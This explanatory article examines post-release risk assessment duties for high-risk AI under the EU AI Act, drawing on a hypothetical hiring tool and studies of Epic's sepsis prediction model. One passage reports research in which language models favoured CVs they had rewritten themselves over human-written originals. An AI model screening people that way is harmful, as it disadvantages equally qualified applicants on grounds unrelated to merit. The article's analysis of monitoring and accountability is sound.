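# Risk assessment of high-risk AI after release: what the law asks of providers and deployers, and whether it can be enforced

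## What is post-deployment risk assessment, and why is a check before release not enough?

Post-deployment risk assessment means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system's risks once people are using it, whether at regular intervals or after an event such as an update or an accident. It supplements the tests a developer runs before release. Lawmakers have started to require it for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed requirements, though the EU has postponed the main ones to December 2027 and August 2028. US law is patchier. New York City requires a yearly audit of some hiring tools, while Colorado repealed its yearly assessments before they applied.

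The approach comes from product safety law. A company that makes lifts or pacemakers has to show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and then watch for faults that appear only in use.

### Providers, deployers and a hiring tool

Suppose a software firm sells a program that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain, a hospital, a bank and several hundred other employers buy it. The AI Act calls the software firm the provider, meaning the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Each employer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The applicants are the people a bad ranking hurts, but they usually have no contract with the software firm.

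A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to special duties because of its use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. The same language model can therefore form part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it drafts an office newsletter.

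The software firm knows how it built and tested the ranking, but it does not see whom the employers hired or how well those people did the job. The supermarket chain sees its own applicants but cannot compare its results with the bank's, and a rejected applicant sees only the rejection. Much of the difficulty of assessing a system after release comes from this information being split among different parties.

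### The Epic sepsis model

The same split exists in medicine, where researchers have documented the case of one sepsis model unusually well. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis risk score and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals switched it on. Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, reported that Epic had based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

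Epic told its customers that the model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains the AUROC as the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

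*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the figure at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The sample covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

The alerts matter more to ward staff than the AUROC. At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis. It raised no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It did flag 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time.

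In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, traced the gap to two of Epic's choices. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a more clinical definition and excluded scores from after the clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong under its own definition. Epic disputed the conclusions, objecting that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms. It also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The threshold objection applies to the alert counts but not to the AUROC, which does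 not depend on any one threshold.

Later research showed the timing problem more clearly. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers examined the model's scores for about 77,000 inpatients. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was largely picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

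This case is evidence for independent checking as much as for checking after release. Epic's definitions were flawed from the first day, and an independent test at an outside hospital could have exposed them before the model went on sale. Regulators may not have reviewed the model before then, either. MedCity News (2026) reported that many AI sepsis tools have operated without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, and that the first FDA clearance for continuous AI monitoring of sepsis went to another company, Bayesian Health, in May 2026. But the hospitals held the evidence, and they had it only once the model was running.

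The Michigan team tested version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and hospitals can tune it on their own patients' data. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis for it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 encounters at four health systems, better than version 1 at every site. False alarms remain common. At a setting that catches 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients have sepsis. In August 2025 Epic counted 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, on version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version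 1.

### How risk appears only in use

A flawed test can lead to trouble after release, but even a good test leaves gaps because it describes one group of people at one moment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that developers mostly test in controlled settings, which cannot account for the variety of real use. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, a 2021 article on medical statistics, describes validation as "only a single snapshot in time".

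The people a system is tested on before release may differ from those it is later used on. The software firm may have tested its ranking on applicants for office jobs in large cities, while the supermarket chain uses it on applicants for warehouse shifts, many of whom have gaps in their employment. At nine hospitals in one network, the figures that Patel and colleagues collected for version 1 of Epic's model range from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Local tuning has not removed the problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that catching 60% of cases with version 2 required an alarm setting of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could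 miss many patients or get far too many alerts.

A system can also be affected by drift, a change over time in its inputs, or in how they relate to outcomes, that makes it perform differently than it did in the developer's tests. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists new coding habits, new laboratory equipment and a changing mix of patients among the causes, and adds that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. The COVID-19 pandemic brought an abrupt change of this sort. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals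 had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. The alerts still burdened nurses, and the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

How people use an AI system's output matters as much as the output itself. Testing a recruitment tool's ranking alone doesn't show whether a recruiter will read all forty applications and treat the ranking as a hint, or invite the top five and never open the rest. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that on a real recruitment platform, lists that recruiters compiled by hand were fairer in terms of gender than lists from the AI alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. An employer may also use the tool for a purpose its maker never intended, such as deciding which current staff to make redundant, and the maker has no test results for that use.

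Finally, a released system may have to process the output of other AI systems. Applicants now use language models to write the CVs that employers screen with language models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models rewrite 2,245 CVs that people had written before such tools were common, and then had the models choose between versions. Most models tended to choose their own text over the human original, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. The experiment used GPT-4o and other models that newer ones have since replaced, so the exact figures may not hold today. Still, a provider that tested its ranking before applicants took up chatbots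 could not have found this effect, and an audit that compares men with women would not test for it.

A system can also distort the records people later use to judge it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe how this happens in hospitals. When clinicians act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the record shows no harm, so the warning looks like a false alarm. The hiring tool creates a similar problem, because employers learn how the people they hired perform but not how those the tool ranked last would have performed. If the software firm retrains the tool on these records, it is training on a group that the tool helped to select.

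### Five instruments that are easy to confuse

The terms for checking a system after release are used loosely. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement, which could cover nearly everything in the table below. Laws set separate duties for these activities, so the narrower meanings are more useful here.

| Instrument | Who acts | What triggers it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
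| Monitoring | The provider, with data from deployers; sometimes a deployer on its own | Nothing in particular: it runs as long as the system is in use | The organisation's own staff, and a regulator that asks |
| Periodic reassessment | The provider or the deployer, depending on the law | A date in the calendar | Management, and in some places a regulator or the public |
| Reassessment after a change | Usually whoever makes the change | An update, a new purpose or a new group of people | The organisation itself, and an outside certifier where the law requires one |
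| Incident reporting | Usually the provider, often after word from a deployer | Harm that the system has caused or may have caused | A public authority |
| Outside audit | Someone independent of the provider | A legal duty, a contract or a researcher's own decision | Whoever commissioned it, and the public if the auditor publishes |

One plan can combine several of these. *SMART*, a 2026 proposal for documenting clinical AI, contains a sample plan with a quarterly review of the model's accuracy, both overall and for subgroups of patients. The plan also calls for a new validation if the AUROC drops below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence rises or falls by more than 10%. The quarterly review takes place even when nothing looks wrong, but the new validation depends on somebody measuring in the meantime. New York City's audit of hiring tools also falls under two headings, because it is yearly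 and carried out by an independent auditor.

A new version of a model needs a fresh assessment even if the old one caused no problems. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, trained version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on its own records and ran it from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 over 198,494 encounters, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis was applied.

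Incident reporting depends on somebody noticing harm, and outsiders often notice first. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from a public database for the years 2020 to 2026. Internal monitoring had detected 24 of them, or 5%. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The true share detected internally is probably higher, because faults that companies find and fix quietly rarely end up in a public database. In hiring, harm may go unreported altogether, because a rejected applicant may not know that a program ranked her.

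The 2021 Michigan study was an outside audit only in the sense that the researchers were outside Epic. Their university's hospital was an Epic customer, so they had the model's scores and the patient records to check the scores against. If the hospital had kept the analysis to itself, it would have been a deployer's own monitoring, and the hundreds of other hospitals running the model would not have learned from it.

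## What must the provider of a high-risk system do after release?

The Michigan researchers checked Epic's sepsis model on their own initiative. The AI Act makes such checks the provider's job. The provider has to plan how to monitor its high-risk system, collect data from use, judge whether the system still meets the legal requirements, update its risk analysis, correct what is wrong and report the worst failures to the authorities. It has to repeat these steps until the system goes out of use. Providers of hiring tools have to start in December 2027.

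The main provisions of the AI Act here are *Article 72* on post-market monitoring (the provider's continuing collection and analysis of data on how its system performs in use), *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 17* on quality management, *Article 20* on corrective action and *Article 73* on serious incidents. The AI Act Service Desk, a European Commission website, publishes the amended text of the first four, and the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces Article 73. These provisions are fairly precise about what a provider must set up and when it must report, but vague about how good the monitoring has to be.

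### The plan and the data

The provider starts with a monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation, the file that shows authorities how the system complies. An authority can therefore read the plan before anything has gone wrong. Article 17 also requires written procedures for monitoring and incident reporting, a schedule for tests, and a document setting out the responsibilities of managers and staff.

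Under Article 72 the provider must collect, document and analyse data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's lifetime, so an email address for complaints would not be enough on its own. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, but the article gives the provider no right to demand them. Unless the software firm's sales contracts oblige employers to send back their hiring results, the firm will monitor only what its own servers record, such as the rankings and perhaps which applications the recruiters opened.

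The analysis must also cover the system's interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". This is relevant to a hiring tool because language models tend to pick CVs that they wrote themselves. Another reason for monitoring is that some systems continue to learn after release, according to a recital of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

How much monitoring a provider must do depends on two standards. Article 72 requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks, while Article 17 requires quality management, which includes monitoring, to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation. These standards can conflict, as when a three-person start-up provides a risky tool that ranks applicants for several hundred employers. Article 17 also requires every provider, whatever its size, to maintain the rigour needed for its system to comply, but no authority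 or court has yet decided what that minimum is. Banks that provide their own credit-scoring systems must also monitor them, but may do so through procedures they already run under financial law.

### Judging "continuous compliance"

The data should allow the provider to evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Few of them set a numerical threshold. The provider itself states how accurate its system is, and the system is then judged against that statement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains incident reporting, counts a system as malfunctioning when it falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation.

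This gives providers a reason to promise less. If Epic had advertised an AUROC of 0.63 for its sepsis model, the Michigan study would have confirmed the claim. Competition has the opposite effect, but only if buyers ask for a performance figure, because a hospital or an employer comparing products will prefer the one with the better figure.

For some systems the evaluation may not be possible. AI agents plan and carry out a series of steps with other software. A recruitment agent, for example, might screen CVs, schedule interviews and send the rejections. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. This reading of the law seems right, since a provider that cannot tell how its system has changed cannot evaluate whether it still complies.

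The findings then go into the provider's risk management. Article 9 describes a continuous process in which the provider

- identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimates the risks under intended use and under foreseeable misuse;
- evaluates any other risks that the monitoring data bring to light;
- adopts measures against them.

Oddly, the article ties the measures to the risks identified initially and does not mention those that monitoring reveals later. The sensible reading is that a risk found through monitoring becomes a known risk and is added to the list at the next review. But the article requires only "regular" review and sets no interval, so the next review may not come soon.

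Article 9 also leaves out risks that the provider cannot reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If recruiters at the supermarket chain never open an application below fifth place, the software firm can redesign the screen or warn them, but it isn't responsible for their working habits beyond that. The risk that remains after all measures must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges this or by what criterion. In practice the provider decides, at least until an authority disagrees.

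The Act is more exact about testing before release, when the provider must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it has defined in advance. Article 72 has no such rule for monitoring after release. A careful provider would use the same metrics and thresholds in its monitoring plan, but the Act does not require this.

### The template is now voluntary

A binding template might have closed part of this gap. The original Article 72(3) required the Commission to adopt one by February 2026, with a list of what every plan must contain. That deadline passed while the EU institutions were negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. The Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), removed the Commission's power to impose a template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a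 template by 2 September 2027. The regulation's preamble calls this template voluntary, though the amended article does not, and explains the change as a way to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation.

The plan is still compulsory, but because the guidance on it will not be binding, an authority can no longer reject a bad plan simply because a required element is missing. It will have to argue that the plan falls short of Article 72's general terms, which is harder when the provider can reply that its approach is proportionate. A provider of a hiring tool that waits for the guidance will also have only three months to write its plan and agree on data with all its customers.

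Providers can already consult guides that Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, published in December 2025, based on a supervised trial with companies. The guides are not binding, according to Inside Privacy's *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act*. AESIA's *Post-market monitoring guideline* has annexes of indicators for the AI system, its infrastructure, user actions, and security. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes the country as a "laboratory" for the Commission's guidance, so parts of the Spanish approach may reappear in the EU template.

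Technical standards could matter more. According to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, a draft European standard on quality management, prEN 18286, turns Article 17 into controls that an organisation can audit, including monitoring. Once the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Nannini and colleagues reported that, as of April 2026, this draft had completed its public consultation, while the drafts on risk management and bias had not yet entered theirs.

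### A plan that a regulator could test

To test a provider's monitoring plan, an outsider needs to know what the provider measures, which value counts as a problem, how often it measures, where the data come from and who is responsible. With this information and the provider's records, an inspector can establish whether the provider followed the plan and how it reacted to the results. If the plan contained only the sentence "We regularly monitor the system for bias and take appropriate action," an inspector could not show that the provider had broken it.

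A short plan for the hiring tool could look like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Metric | Threshold for action | Frequency | Data source | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's shortlisting rate divided by men's, by occupation | Below 0.85, with at least 1,000 applicants of each sex | Every quarter | Totals from employers, added together | Head of compliance |
| Share of suitable applicants that the tool ranked in the bottom half | Above 10% | Every quarter | 400 random applications, which two recruiters assess without seeing the ranking | Head of testing |
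| Average gain in rank when a language model rewrites a CV | More than 5 places in 100 | Every six months, and after each update | 200 test CVs and three widely used language models | Head of testing |
| Share of applications below the top ten that recruiters open | Below 20% at any employer | Every month | The tool's usage logs | Head of customer support |

The plan also needs two rules. First, when a figure crosses its threshold, the person responsible opens an investigation within five working days and records the outcome in the risk management file. Second, if the employers who send totals account for less than half of all applications, the quarter counts as unmonitored and the head of compliance has to tell the board. Without the second rule, the provider's easiest way to keep a clean record would be to stop asking employers for data.

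The random sample in the second row makes up for the missing records on rejected applicants. It costs money because two recruiters have to read 400 applications every quarter, and a provider might well argue that this expense is disproportionate.

The specimen plan leaves out ethnic origin, but a real plan should include it. EU data protection law gives ethnic origin special protection. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in 2026, lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary, and it bars them from passing the data to anyone else. Each employer would therefore have to do its own counting and send the software firm only totals. Article 4a allows deployers to do this counting but does not require it.

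### Correcting the system

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for warehouse jobs in one quarter, and employers shortlist 160 of the women and 200 of the men. The women's rate is 16% and the men's 20%, a ratio of 0.80, which is below the threshold.

Article 20 requires a provider to take corrective action immediately if it considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act. The software firm therefore cannot avoid the duty by declining to draw a conclusion from figures it holds. A ratio of 0.80 doesn't prove a breach, since the women may, for instance, have had less warehouse experience. But a firm that ignores a threshold it set will struggle to explain why it had no reason to look further. If it finds a fault, it can repair the system, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, and it must inform distributors and, where applicable, the employers.

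If the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in the sense of Article 79(1), it must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market. It must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem if there is one. Here too the provider makes the first assessment, so a firm that regards the low ratio as an ordinary accuracy defect may fix it and tell only its customers.

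### Serious incidents

Article 73 leaves the provider less room. It must report every serious incident, a failure of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49). The European Commission's draft guidance suggests how to read each of them:

- Death, or serious harm to a person's health. A stay in hospital that would otherwise have been unnecessary can be enough.
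- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Both adjectives count, so a power cut that engineers repair the same afternoon would probably not qualify. The loss of specialised equipment that is not readily available could.
- Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The draft confines this to infringements that interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale.
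- Serious harm to property or the environment. Property should be unfit for its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

This guidance is still only a draft. The Act required it by August 2025, but the European Commission published the draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, no final version had appeared by the summer, and there was still no sign of one in early December 2026. The draft itself is incomplete and has bracketed dots where some examples should be.

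Providers need the final version because the definition is hard to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized many of its terms as undefined or vague. An academic commentary, *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, asks how different companies could apply the seriousness threshold uniformly when the whole reporting procedure depends on it.

The deadlines are clearer. They are outer limits, and the provider often has to report sooner.

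| Event | Report immediately when | Latest report after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident in general | The provider establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | 15 days |
| Death of a person | The provider or the deployer establishes or suspects a causal link | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | The provider or deployer becomes aware of it | 2 days |

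A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Under the draft guidance, the two-day limit applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

The words "where applicable, the deployer" in Article 73 make it unclear whether the reporting deadline runs from when the provider or the deployer becomes aware of an incident. If an employer learns of an incident on the first day of the month and tells the software firm on the tenth, the firm might have fifteen days left to report it, or only six. In the draft guidance, the deadline mostly runs from when the provider becomes aware, but the passage on infrastructure refers to "the provider/deployer". Under the same guidance, deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours, so the problem would be rare if they comply.

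The law includes a "reasonable likelihood" of a causal link because certainty can take months. Under the draft guidance, a failure is a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The link may run through a person's decision. The draft's examples include a doctor who relies on a faulty image analysis and gives the wrong treatment, and an employer that considers only the applicants who passed a discriminatory CV filter. So a provider cannot justify failing to report by saying that a human made the final decision. It does have a defence if unexpected errors by users caused the harm. A provider that needs more time to investigate may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

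After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can still meet its duty to correct faults immediately by notifying the authorities first and then making the repair. The draft guidance gives examples of changes to watch for, such as updating the component that failed, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and editing log files. A hiring tool that retrains itself every night could destroy the evidence without anyone intending it, so its provider would be wise to keep a copy of each version.

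The provider sends the report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, and that authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. A fault in a tool used across the EU may therefore require several reports. Since July 2026, there has been an exception for many systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model. Providers of these systems report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor.

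### Discrimination has no date

Such deadlines suit a death or a power failure, because each happens at a particular time and place and somebody notices. They are harder to apply to an unfair rejection, which looks the same as a fair one.

In the warehouse example, with 1,000 applicants of each sex and no real difference in treatment, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 200 men to 160 women shortlisted about one time in fifty, so the provider has good reason to investigate. At a single employer with 50 applicants of each sex, the same rates would put ten men and eight women on the shortlist, and chance would produce a gap of two or more in most quarters. Neither that employer nor the women it turned down can tell that anything is wrong. Someone has to combine the figures from many employers, and usually only the provider can do so.

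The European Commission's draft guidance names a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender as a reportable case, but only large-scale infringements count, and nobody can know the scale without collecting the numbers and adding them up. The Commission set this threshold because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. However, a provider that never compares groups may never become aware of an incident, in which case the fifteen-day reporting period does not start.

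A provider that has the numbers must still judge whether they show an infringement of EU law. A low ratio is not enough in itself, because an employer can sometimes justify a criterion that disadvantages one group, such as holding a forklift licence. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused the harm, but it sets no similarly low standard for whether the law was broken, which a court may settle only years later. If the same unlawful pattern appears in three member states at once, it may count as a widespread infringement. Although the pattern took several quarters to detect, the provider would then have to report it within two days.

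Many of the sudden events fall under other laws. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so a death after a missed diagnosis is reported under the rules for medical devices. The same limit applies to providers of other high-risk systems that already have equivalent reporting duties. The draft guidance extends this limit to AI in electricity, water and traffic systems and to much of the financial sector, although another passage treats some infrastructure failures as reportable under the AI Act as well. In these sectors, Article 73 is left with infringements of fundamental rights, the kind of harm its deadlines fit worst.

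Discrimination can come to light through a single event, such as an update that suddenly rejects everyone with a foreign address or a newspaper investigation. When it emerges more slowly, a fixed threshold in the monitoring plan would help. If the head of compliance is shown the ratio of 0.80 on 14 April, the firm can hardly claim later that it did not know, because there is a record of the figure, the date and who saw it. Article 20 would then apply even if no one could point to a specific incident. A firm that had chosen not to compare men with women would have no such record, and it is unclear whether "proportionate" monitoring under Article 72 permits that choice.

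## What must the organisation using the system do?

The AI Act gives employers their own duties, although Article 72 does not oblige them to send their figures to the software firm. Article 26 governs how every deployer uses a high-risk system from day to day, and Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. For hiring tools, both articles apply from December 2027. An employer must act when something comes to its attention, but neither article sets a date by which it must re-examine its tool.

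### Daily use under Article 26

An employer must follow the instructions for use, the document in which the provider explains what the system is for and how to operate it. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. The supermarket chain's input data probably include the selection criteria its recruiters enter, so it would be hard to defend using criteria copied from an office vacancy for a warehouse job.

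The employer must then monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so the provider largely decides how closely its customers monitor it. If the instructions tell employers to count shortlisted men and women every month, the supermarket chain has to do so. If they only advise regular checks, it is hard to say what the chain has failed to do. Detailed instructions would get the software firm the data it needs, but would make its product look like more work than a competitor's. Banks can again rely on their existing procedures under financial law.

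Employers must keep the system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Six months is short for uncovering discrimination, because an applicant whom the tool ranked last in January may not hear of a suspicious pattern until September, when the employer may already have deleted the record. The duty covers only logs under the employer's control. When the tool runs on the provider's servers, most of the logs will be there, and the provider has a similar six-month duty to keep them.

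Nannini and colleagues describe AI recruitment agents that work through an applicant-tracking system, a calendar, email and the employer's personnel database. To reconstruct why such an agent rejected someone, an employer may have to combine records from several suppliers, but Article 26 covers only the logs of the high-risk system itself.

An employer must suspend its use of the tool if it has reason to consider that the tool, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. The employer does not need proof of the risk, but suspending the tool would force a chain with thousands of open applications to read them by hand, which gives its managers a motive not to conclude that there may be a risk.

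A single employer will seldom have enough applicants to detect that the tool shortlists women at a low rate, so it is more likely to learn this from the provider. If the provider warns its customers, every employer that reads the warning has reason to consider whether it must suspend the tool.

When an employer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The provider normally files the formal report under Article 73. If the employer cannot reach the provider, perhaps because the provider has gone out of business, the reporting rules of Article 73 apply to the employer instead.

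Article 26 contains only one yearly duty. Deployers of systems that identify people from biometric data after the event, for example from recorded video, must report each year on how they have used them.

A breach of Article 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit is the lower of the two figures for small and medium-sized companies and, now, for the somewhat larger firms that EU law calls small mid-caps.

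### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 covers far fewer organisations. It requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment when they use a system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The same duty applies to anyone who uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

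Ordinary private employers do not have to write an assessment. A public hospital that buys a hiring tool must write one, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool need not. A bank must assess its credit-scoring system but not its hiring tool. These rules match the risk to applicants poorly, since a supermarket chain may well reject more people in a month than a hospital does in a year.

The assessment has six elements. For the hospital, they could look like this:

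- how it will use the tool in its own procedures, for instance to sort applications for nursing posts before a recruiter reads them;
- for how long and how often it intends to use the tool;
- which people and groups the tool is likely to affect, such as nurses who trained abroad;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
- how human oversight will work under the instructions for use;
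- what the hospital will do if the risks materialise, including who is responsible and how applicants can complain.

None of these elements is a measurement, so the hospital can describe the risk that the tool marks down nurses who trained abroad without finding out how often it does. The hospital could hardly know this before first use, but the article does not require it to find out later either.

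The duty applies to the first use. In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one that the provider carried out. Afterwards it must take "the necessary steps to update the information" if it considers that any of the six elements has changed or is out of date. This wording is weaker than Article 26, where it is enough that the deployer has reason to consider something. Read literally, the wording means that a hospital that has not thought about its assessment for three years owes no update. A court may reject that reading because it would reward neglect, but the duty does not yet apply and there is no case law.

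The hospital must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, using a template that the AI Office is to develop. It is unclear from Article 27 whether the hospital must also send the authority updates, so the version on file may date from before the tool had ranked any applicants.

Penalties for breaching Article 27 are also less certain than those for breaching Article 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the list of fines in Article 99 covers breaches of Article 26 but not of Article 27. Member states must still provide penalties for every infringement, so each will have to set its own penalty for a missing assessment. Each state also decides to what extent it fines public bodies, and Article 27 is aimed mainly at them.

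The supermarket chain will probably still have to carry out an impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation systematically evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that significantly affect them. A hiring tool will often meet this test. The GDPR also requires a review where necessary, at least when the risk changes. When the chain carries out the assessment, Article 26 of the AI Act requires it to use the information in the provider's instructions.

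A hospital may have to carry out both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment. Originally the AI Act provided only that the first should complement the second. Since July 2026 a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment, or copy them, where they already meet an obligation under Article 27. This avoids some duplicate work, but not much if the data protection assessment concentrates on data security, which has little to do with why a tool ranks older nurses lower.

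### What passes between employer and software firm

The Act obliges the employer and the software firm to share only part of what each of them knows about the tool.

| Information | Who has it | What the AI Act requires | What the contract has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the employer interviewed and hired, and how they performed | Employer | Informing the provider "where relevant" | Which figures, how often and in what form |
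| Applicants' complaints | Employer | Informing the provider if they reveal a risk or a serious incident, or are otherwise relevant to monitoring | Whether the employer forwards the rest |
| Stated accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Provider | Including them in the instructions for use | Access to more detailed test results |
| A fault that breaches the Act's requirements | Provider | Correcting it and informing deployers where applicable | Help while the tool is suspended |
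| An ordinary update | Provider | No express duty in Articles 20, 26 or 72 | Advance notice and new test results |
| Results at other employers | Provider | No general duty to share them | Anonymous figures for comparison |

The deployer's duty to inform the provider is circular, because Article 26 tells deployers to do so "in accordance with Article 72", and Article 72 leaves open whether deployers send anything. An employer that sends nothing can argue that nothing relevant occurred.

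The Act requires the software firm to have a written agreement with its suppliers, but no comparable agreement with the employers. If the hiring tool contains another company's language model, the agreement must specify what information, technical access and other help the firm will receive from that company. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

A deployer can get more information by altering the tool than by using it as intended. If it makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system, and the original provider must then give it technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. The supermarket chain, which does not modify the tool, gets only the instructions.

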